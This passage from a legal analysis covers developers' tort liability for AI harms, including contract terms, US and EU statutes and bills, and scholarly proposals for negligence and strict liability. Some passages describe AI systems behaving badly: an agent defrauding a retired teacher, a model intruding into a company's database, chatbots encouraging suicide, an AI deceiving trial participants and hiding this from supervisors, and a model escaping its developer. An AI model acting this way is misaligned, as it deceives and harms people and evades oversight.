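St. Clair's distinction between her own use and other people's use seems sound. Someone who opens an account to post messages would not expect to be agreeing on where she can sue if strangers use the company's AI to undress her in a picture. But companies write these clauses broadly, and OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" its services. If the injured cyclist used ChatGPT at work, OpenAI could argue that his claim belonged in arbitration, even though somebody else asked the question that led to the crash.

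Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death from an allergic reaction after a meal at a Disney resort restaurant. The company said he had agreed to arbitrate when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry, so no court ruled on it. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), a federal appeals court in California held that the arbitration clause in a mobile phone contract did not cover a dispute with a television company that later joined the same corporate group. A court that follows this approach would probably let the cyclist sue.

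### Why business customers are different

Liability caps and indemnities (promises to cover someone else's liability) matter most between a developer and the businesses that build on its model. A business customer usually loses only money, and courts already tend to leave such losses to the contract. The customer can also compare suppliers, buy insurance and sometimes negotiate, so the main reasons for refusing to enforce a patient's waiver do not apply.

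OpenAI's business terms require arbitration and cap recovery at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, according to the automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Suppose the pharmacy chain paid a developer $600,000 over that period, and the injured cyclist wins $5 million from the chain alone. If a similar cap covers the chain's claim against the developer, the chain can recover at most $600,000 and must bear the other $4.4 million, however careless the developer was.

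An indemnity can also shift the cost to the pharmacy chain when the cyclist sues the developer. OpenAI's ordinary terms of use require businesses that use its services to cover its costs from third parties' claims related to that use. If the chain had made a similar promise, the developer could pay the cyclist and then recover the money from the chain.

California courts usually do not read a general indemnity clause as covering the protected company's own active negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it. OpenAI's clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence, so a customer could refuse to pay for a crash caused by OpenAI's careless testing. The indemnity also protects a developer only up to what the customer can pay, and a start-up with $50,000 in the bank cannot cover a $5 million judgment.

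Developers sometimes promise to protect their customers instead. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer businesses that build on its models an indemnity against claims that the output infringes intellectual property, with some exceptions. The indemnity would not cover a pharmacy chain sued over a crash.

Courts also enforce choice-of-court clauses more readily against business users. In October 2025 a federal judge in California transferred an antitrust suit by Eliza Labs, which makes AI agents, to Texas under X's terms. The judge found no "grave inconvenience" that would justify ignoring the clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025).

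| Claimant | Warning | Waiver or cap | Arbitration or choice of court |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | May help disprove carelessness or shift some fault to the user | Doubtful for bodily injury, stronger for lost money; minors can often cancel | Usually binds adults who had clear notice |
| User's family | Same effect as against the user | A valid waiver by the user can defeat the claim in California | Arbitration clauses often bind relatives in Texas and Florida, usually not in California |
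| Business customer | Makes reliance harder to justify | Usually valid, except for wilful harm | Usually binding |
| Bystander | May shift some fault to the user | No effect | No effect, unless the bystander has an account and the clause covers the claim |

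## Statutes that would remove or add obstacles

Judges made most of the rules that limit negligence suits against developers, including those on waivers, and legislatures can change them. By early December 2026, California had abolished one defence, and a European Union directive on defective software was days from taking effect. Congress had passed none of the federal bills discussed here. Those bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

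### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a defective AI.

The bill treats every AI system as a product. Its definition covers any software, application or tool that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by computational methods. This includes hosted chatbots, so a developer could not defend against the federal claim by arguing that its chatbot is a service, as Character Technologies tried in *Garcia*. The definition is also broad enough to cover ordinary tax software.

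A claimant could sue on any of four grounds:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- The developer was careless in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer took all possible care.

The first ground resembles negligence, but unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable," the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. State negligence claims would remain available alongside the new claim, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

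The bill's list of harms would change the law most, because it includes financial injury, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which negligence law mostly leaves out. The retired teacher whom an AI agent tricked out of $200,000 could sue, and so could ChatGPT users who allege psychosis without physical injury. Companies such as Hugging Face might still be unable to sue. The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but the section that creates the claim mentions only government attorneys, individuals and classes of individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being.

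Developers could no longer enforce terms, in contracts with deployers or in users' terms of service, that waive a right, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. OpenAI's arbitration clause and xAI's choice of Texas courts would probably fail. A $100 cap is hardly reasonable for an injury such as a broken arm, but a $600,000 cap for a business customer is more debatable. A state could not easily ban arbitration clauses in this way, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws against them.

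A deployer, such as the pharmacy chain in the example, could ask to be dismissed from the suit if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. The chain would lose that protection if it had intentionally misused the model or had substantially modified it in a way the developer had not authorised or anticipated. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the chain could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. The rule for shared fault is confusing, because it makes each company "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of the harm it caused.

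The bill would leave some obstacles in place. It requires proximate cause without defining it, so OpenAI could still argue that a user's suicide broke the chain of causation. It also does not mention Section 230, and no statute can override a First Amendment defence.

Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings seem to rest on chatbot suits in which no court had decided liability. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questions the fairness of applying the bill to harm that happened before it became law. That objection is strongest for strict liability and financial loss, since developers already owed a duty of care to avoid physical injury. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* tracker still listed the bill as introduced.

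In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for state legislatures. It would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void business contracts that shift the developer's liability to others.

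### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which LASST cites in its suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another person or company. OpenAI could therefore still argue in *Raine* that ChatGPT did not cause the death, or that the user misused it. A developer could still blame a deployer or a criminal.

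The banned defence is hard to separate from the permitted ones. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the developer may not argue that it owes nothing because the agent chose to delete them, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen such behaviour. Much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same, so a judge might have to tell the jury to use evidence of the agent's independence only to decide what the developer should have expected.

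Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the bill's prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. If Choi is right that blaming the model would probably fail as a defense anyway, AB 316 mostly saves claimants from arguing the point in each case. It does not create a duty of care or change the rules about suicide and third parties.

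### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has changed its strict liability rules for all products. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so a chatbot launched in 2024 can come under the new rules if it is substantially updated after that date.

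The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) classifies software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so Europe has its own version of the dispute over the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper defective. A developer could compare a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine to that column. The claimant's best reply is that, under the new directive's introductory text, manufacturers should design algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour and remain liable for behaviour they did not expect.

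Claimants can recover for some losses that American negligence law treats with suspicion:

- Psychological injury: the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. A diagnosed psychosis should qualify even if the user never hurt himself, while ordinary distress would not.
- Lost data: a person can recover for destroyed or corrupted data, including the cost of restoring it. There is usually no loss to compensate if a free backup exists, and leaks fall under other laws.

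But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hosting company could not recover for its corrupted files. Individuals cannot claim for data they use professionally, even if they also use it personally. A freelance photographer could therefore not recover for lost work files, even if they included family pictures. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, so the retired teacher could not use it to recover her money.

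A claimant must still prove that the system was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to produce evidence as ordered, if the system did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, without explaining how the model works inside. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The change matters most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. American claimants, by comparison, already need to show only a probability above 50 percent.

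A third party's act does not reduce what the developer owes for a defect. If a French court found a chatbot defective because it helped a gunman, the developer would owe the victims full compensation. In an American state with several liability, it might owe only 10 percent of the damages. The injured person's own fault can still reduce or end the claim. Neither a contract nor national law may exclude or cap the liability, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

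The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a paid app is liable for the model's defects, but the original developer is not. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for its model or collects users' personal data for purposes beyond improving the software. Some open-weight models may not qualify, because the directive describes open-source software as something anyone may freely use and modify, and some developers release weights under licences that restrict use.

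Two defences will probably matter to AI developers. A developer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. It is also not liable if it never placed the model on the market or put it into service, a defence that could cover a model stolen before release.

European claimants can still sue in negligence under national law, which varies. French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, for example, while German law generally does not. The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the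 proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new rules easing proof therefore cover claims about defects but not claims about carelessness.

### The RISE Act and professional users

Some American bills would protect developers instead. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would make a developer immune from liability for its model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limits, and a specification of the model's intended behaviour, including its hidden standing instructions. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures.

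Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals should verify a model's output and stand behind their advice. She denies that her bill gives AI blanket immunity, and the immunity does exclude recklessness, wilful misconduct and fraud. But the bill defines "error" to include false output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so it would protect developers from ordinary negligence claims even when the harm was foreseeable.

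Suppose the pharmacy customer had spoken to a pharmacist, who asked a developer's model about the tablets and passed on its wrong answer. If the developer had published the required documents, neither the customer nor the cyclist could sue it for negligence. The customer could sue the pharmacist. States disagree about whether health professionals owe a duty to strangers whom their patients injure on the road, so the cyclist might be left with only a claim against the customer, who had done nothing wrong. The immunity would not apply if the customer had asked the chain's chatbot herself.

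The bill also gives a developer that discovers a serious fault 30 days to update its documents. If someone is injured during that period, the developer keeps its immunity unless it was reckless. Requiring disclosure would help a careful professional avoid known faults, but it would do little about an error that the documents could not have revealed and the professional could not have detected.

The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*.

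### The Illinois bill on catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for the largest disasters. It covered "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
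- A model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would have protected a developer from liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report. This protection covered harm that a model had only "materially enabled", so it would have extended to a developer whose model helped a terrorist build a weapon.

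Oddly, under these thresholds a careless developer would have remained liable if its model helped someone poison 99 people, but not if it helped someone poison 100. The condition about following the protocol concerned the period before release, so a developer that carelessly stopped monitoring for misuse a month after release could apparently have kept its protection.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, praising "approaches like this" for focusing on serious harm from the most advanced systems, according to Quartz (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the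 bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been silent about the shield. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier praise, because the shield was the bill's main legal effect.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead backed SB 315, a safety law without SB 3444's liability shield, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

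### Federal bills that could override state law

Negligence is state law, so a federal statute could affect every suit discussed so far. Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

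Whether such a law would block negligence claims depends on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boating statute overrode any state "law or regulation" on safety standards. The U.S. Supreme Court let a widower sue over an unguarded propeller because the phrase did not cover judge-made tort law and the statute separately preserved such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a statute that overrode state "requirements" for medical devices blocked a patient's negligence claim. The phrase in the June draft looks more like the one in the boating statute, and ordinary negligence law does not target AI. AB 316 is more vulnerable to being overridden because it applies only to AI.

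Supporters of a single federal rulebook point to the number of competing state proposals. AI Frontiers counted more than 1,000 AI bills in mid-2025, most of them in the states. Its article argues that small companies cannot afford to track them all, and that judges and state officials may lack the expertise to set safety standards. But a federal law that blocked state rules without setting its own would leave injured people with less protection. The article concedes that tort suits will remain the default until Congress acts. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

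Two Senate efforts would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state law. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override certain state AI laws but let states give greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, senators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower duty to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, but had not published any text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If only the government could enforce that duty, and the override covered tort law, injured people would lose a state claim without gaining a federal one.

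The White House has also asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. In 2005, Congress similarly barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Supporters argue that the criminal should bear the blame, but a developer that hosts its model can often see the misuse and cut off the user, which a gun maker cannot do. An AI statute modelled on the gun law would threaten most of Joshi's suit over the Florida State shooting. If it included the gun law's exception for negligent entrustment, it could still allow Doe's claim that OpenAI ignored her report about a named user.

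The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has urged Congress to do nearly the opposite. It recommends joint and several liability for AI harms and suggests limiting how far powerful developers can use indemnities to pass the cost to others.

### Safety laws as evidence of care

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, though Illinois also requires independent audits. Injured people cannot sue under these laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois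 law has no private right of action, and the state attorneys general enforce the other two.

A claimant who already has a negligence claim could still use these statutes to prove breach. Suppose a developer's published plan promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons. It skips the test for one model, and a terrorist uses that model to kill 60 people. The families could argue negligence per se, and in California the developer would then have to rebut a presumption that it was careless. The families would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack.

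The presumption would rarely help in the suits now before the courts. SB 53 was meant to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, not harms like a single user's suicide.

A developer's safety plan could be useful evidence even without the presumption. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury should have been able to consider a police department's driving rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. A jury could consider a safety plan in the same way, and because the plan is public, a claimant can quote it before discovery. The plan does not bind the jury, which could find that the developer promised more than reasonable care requires, or that it promised much less.

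Developers will also rely on these laws, because complying with a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care, though usually not a complete defence. One exception is *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court held that an aspirin maker did not have to print warnings in Spanish, because regulators required them only in English. Courts have less reason to defer to the safety laws, which mostly let each developer write its own plan. The AI LEAD Act would favour claimants more. Breaking an applicable safety law would make a system defective with respect to the risk the law addresses, while the court would only have to consider compliance as a factor.

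According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have shielded developers from liability if they met standards set by third parties, even when no statute contained those standards.

Courts may also get guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by the torts scholar Mark Geistfeld. The project will produce "Principles", which recommend rules where there is too little case law to restate. No court has to follow them, but judges have often adopted the Institute's views on torts. A recommendation on developers' duties towards victims of misuse, for example, could influence courts in states that have no precedent on the question.

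### Laws and bills against the obstacles

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Obstacles it removes or lowers | Obstacles it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Product status, financial and emotional loss, waivers and arbitration | Leaves causation and free speech defences; companies may be unable to sue |
| California AB 316 | In force | The defence that the AI acted autonomously | Leaves foreseeability, causation and other people's fault |
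| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after December 9 | Product status for software, proof of defect, psychological injury, waivers, third parties' acts | Leaves pure economic loss, companies' losses and non-commercial open-source software |
| RISE Act | Not passed | None | Adds immunity for errors when professionals use the model |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Sent back to committee in May | None | Would add a shield against negligence claims for catastrophes |
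| Great American AI Act | Draft | None | Could override state laws aimed at AI development, probably not ordinary negligence |
| California, New York and Illinois safety laws | In force in California; January 2027 in the other two | Proof of breach, mainly after catastrophes | Compliance helps the developer show care |

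## Two scholarly proposals: a wider negligence duty and strict liability

Judges created most of the obstacles to these suits and could remove some without a statute. Ramakrishnan wants them to keep negligence as the main rule for developers and extend it in two places. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, making them pay for the harm they cause however careful they had been. The two disagree about whether a court can call a release careless when nobody knew how to make the model safer, and about who should bear the risks of a technology that benefits many people who never pay for it.

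### A duty that borrows from criminal law

The retired teacher whom an AI agent tricked out of $200,000 probably has no negligence claim under existing law, because she lost only money. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says plausible things about the markets, and somebody loses money by acting on them. The trader owes that person nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Few people would object to that result, but existing law treats the developer of a fraudulent agent the same way.

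Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to recognise a new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. The duty would cover fraud and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress, such as sexualised conversation with a child. A developer that had taken reasonable care would still not be liable.

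Abolishing the limits on claims for financial and emotional harm would be simpler, but it would go too far. Users could sue a developer for carelessly distressing them by retiring a model they had grown attached to, as some users had to GPT-4o. A general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to lawsuits if a student later cheated people online. Ramakrishnan's narrower duty would not apply to the developer or the teacher in these cases.

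One argument for the duty is that leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against dangerous behaviour in their models, and governments may have regulated less as a result. This seems the weakest argument, because the law normally holds people to a promise for the benefit of those who relied on it, and the retired teacher had probably never heard of these promises.

A more persuasive argument is that the developer made the agent. In *Moore*, New York's highest court let a negligent supervision claim proceed against a bank that had only employed the fraudster, whereas a developer shapes its agent's tendencies through training. Researchers have found advanced models deceiving people in tests. Courts have also created new torts when the existing ones no longer met public expectations, as they did for invasions of privacy.

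The same method could help victims of an intrusion. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on an investigation. Hugging Face was in much the same position. A court could borrow from the federal computer crime statute and require developers to take care that their models do not break in. Hugging Face might then recover the cost of its investigation without proving property damage.

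Courts would have to decide when a model's behaviour is close enough to a crime. A person commits fraud only if they know a statement is false and want someone to rely on it. Suppose an agent invents an investment fund to get money from the teacher, and an ordinary chatbot names a nonexistent fund when asked for suggestions. The agent's behaviour resembles fraud and the chatbot's resembles an honest mistake, even though their messages might be identical. To distinguish them, a judge could look at what each system had been told to do, what information it had, and whether it hid anything from its operator.

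That seems workable in clear cases, since juries already infer people's intentions from what they do. Borderline cases, such as an AI sales agent that exaggerates, will be harder, but courts could use the existing case law on how much a human salesperson may exaggerate. Ramakrishnan would start by having developers compensate people for lies that a reasonable person might believe, and leaves open whether developers should also compensate someone who believed an absurd lie.

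### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

The teacher would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan's other proposed change would make this easier by adapting the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The classic case is *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not show what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but the English court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless.

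Under the proposed rule, a claimant who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could go to the jury without expert testimony or internal documents. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction, but it would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Products liability already has a similar rule, under which a clear malfunction can be evidence of a defect.

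An older form of *res ipsa loquitur* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the cause of the injury. This is harder to show when a deployer has adapted the model and a user has prompted it. Ramakrishnan therefore builds on the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which the test is whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position were careless.

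A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. Under either definition, a chatbot malfunctions if it encourages a user to commit suicide or confirms his delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The rule could therefore help the claimants in *Raine* and in the suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg.

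It would not cover every answer that contributes to a death. Ramakrishnan describes a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, receives factual information about suicide, and later uses it to kill himself. The chatbot has not obviously malfunctioned. A medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis has not obviously malfunctioned either, but one that invents plainly false medical facts has. The pharmacy chatbot that told a customer she could drive after taking a sedating medicine probably malfunctioned too, especially if the packet warned against driving.

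In the fraud example, the teacher could show the jury the agent's messages and prove that the investment never existed. The developer could respond with evidence that it had tested the agent for deception and monitored its conversations. The teacher would not need to hire an expert to explain what other tests the developer should have run, which helps because independent experts can be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

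A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when carelessness raises the malfunction rate more. Suppose eight careful developers and two careless ones each run agents that perform a million tasks. Each careful developer's agents commit one fraud and each careless developer's commit ten, so the careful developers cause 8 frauds in total and the careless ones cause 20. About 71 percent of the frauds come from careless developers, so a jury that infers carelessness from a fraud would usually be right. If carelessness only triples the rate, the careless developers cause 6 of 14 frauds, or 43 percent, and the jury would be wrong more often than right.

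The rule therefore works better for behaviour that developers know how to prevent than for faults that even careful developers cannot yet remove, however shocking the result. For those faults, it comes close to the strict liability that Judge Cason rejected in *Walters*. Ramakrishnan replies that an egregious malfunction suggests the developer either missed a serious risk it should have found or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

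Making proof easier may also reduce how much claimants uncover about companies. Claimants who need to prove carelessness investigate companies, and in the car industry such investigations have helped trigger recalls. Ramakrishnan accepts some loss of information because it seems unfair to make an injured person with a strong case pay for research that benefits everyone else. Claimants would still have a reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, since it can lead to punitive damages.

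### Treating developers as professionals

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma shares Choi's view that courts could judge developers as they judge doctors, by the established practices of their field. Choi thinks this would bring some transparency, because experts would have to testify about what the industry does.

The proposal could let some plaintiffs avoid the bar on purely financial losses, which Choi notes does not apply to professional malpractice. This would mainly help a developer's own customers. The accountants in *Ultramares* were professionals but owed no duty of care to a lender who was not their client, and the retired teacher would be in the same position as that lender.

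A professional standard is also awkward when a handful of companies make the leading models, because those companies would largely set the custom by which courts judged them. If they all skipped an expensive test, skipping it might become acceptable practice. Medicine has many more practitioners, and licensing boards can discipline them. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would use malpractice law more selectively, as one of several templates for cases in which a person and an AI agent plan a task together.

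### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone even if he took reasonable precautions. The framework he presented in February 2026 combines strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

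Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the fact that a developer profits from a model while other people bear much of its risk. He compares this with pollution. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much harm each ton does, but nobody can set a similar tax on a training run. A court can instead wait until a model hurts someone and then make the developer pay.

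Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Weil thinks it would encourage more safety research, because developers would save money whenever they discovered a new way to prevent harm. Negligence gives them less reason to do that research, since following well-established practices is usually enough to meet their duty of care.

Choi is less sure about strict liability. It works well when a company knows how to prevent accidents cheaply but needs a reason to do so. If developers do not know how to prevent the harm, it becomes a penalty for releasing the model at all. Weil partly intends this effect, because he thinks a developer should sometimes proceed more slowly. Choi acknowledges that strict liability makes sense for people who believe AI is not ready for release.

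Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree more deeply about harm that no known precaution could have prevented. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence cannot reach such cases because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which a drug maker's duty of care extended to keeping a drug off the market. A developer that told a jury it could not control a dangerous model might even expose itself to punitive damages.

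*Lance* supports Ramakrishnan, but *Walters* and the Gilead case give some support to Weil's worry, because both courts were reluctant to let claimants challenge a company's basic decisions about what to develop or release. Judges would probably be more willing to let a jury consider the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Causation is also simpler under strict liability, because the claimant has to link the injury only to the model, not to a skipped safety test. Weil thinks claimants will often be unable to prove the link to a skipped test because the models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when requiring it would defeat a class of good claims. For instance, many courts presume that people would have followed a warning that a manufacturer failed to give. But courts do not always relax the requirement. California,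 for example, refuses to compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Strict liability alone would not make a developer pay for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

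For example, suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $10 million. The developer can pay only $10 billion, so its own expected cost is $100,000, and the other $9.9 million falls on everybody else. Suppose the same conduct also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident, for which the developer can afford to pay compensation. If the court adds $990 million in punitive damages after that accident, the expected cost of the award is $9.9 million, the same amount that would otherwise fall on others.

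| Event | Chance | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, counting all the harm | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Catastrophe, counting only what the developer can pay | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $0.1 million |
| Punitive damages after the smaller accident | 1 in 100 | $990 million | $9.9 million |

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

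This example works as stated only if the smaller accident was almost certain. If it had a 50 percent chance beforehand, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to double the award. Juries would therefore need to estimate the chance of the accident as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

Neither estimate will be reliable. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and another at 0.02 percent, the first estimate would support an award ten times as large. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but argues that regulators face it too. A regulator must decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, without a jury's knowledge of how a particular system failed.

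A developer could also learn to avoid the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If it cut the chance of the smaller accident in the table from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, its expected punitive damages would fall from $9.9 million to $0.99 million, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil recognised this problem in a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely preventing the small accident is linked to preventing the large one.

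The plan fails if a catastrophe gives no warning, because a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never give anyone grounds for the smaller lawsuit. Weil concedes this, though he sees no strong reason to expect a model to behave this way.

Chen's economic model of AI-powered products partly supports the idea. Chen finds that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can leave society better off. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone cannot produce the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

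### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

A court could adopt the strict liability part of Weil's plan by classifying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The Restatement requires that such an activity remain highly risky even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A model that escapes from a careful developer fits this requirement. Misuse fits it less well, because a terrorist who uses a model to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care.

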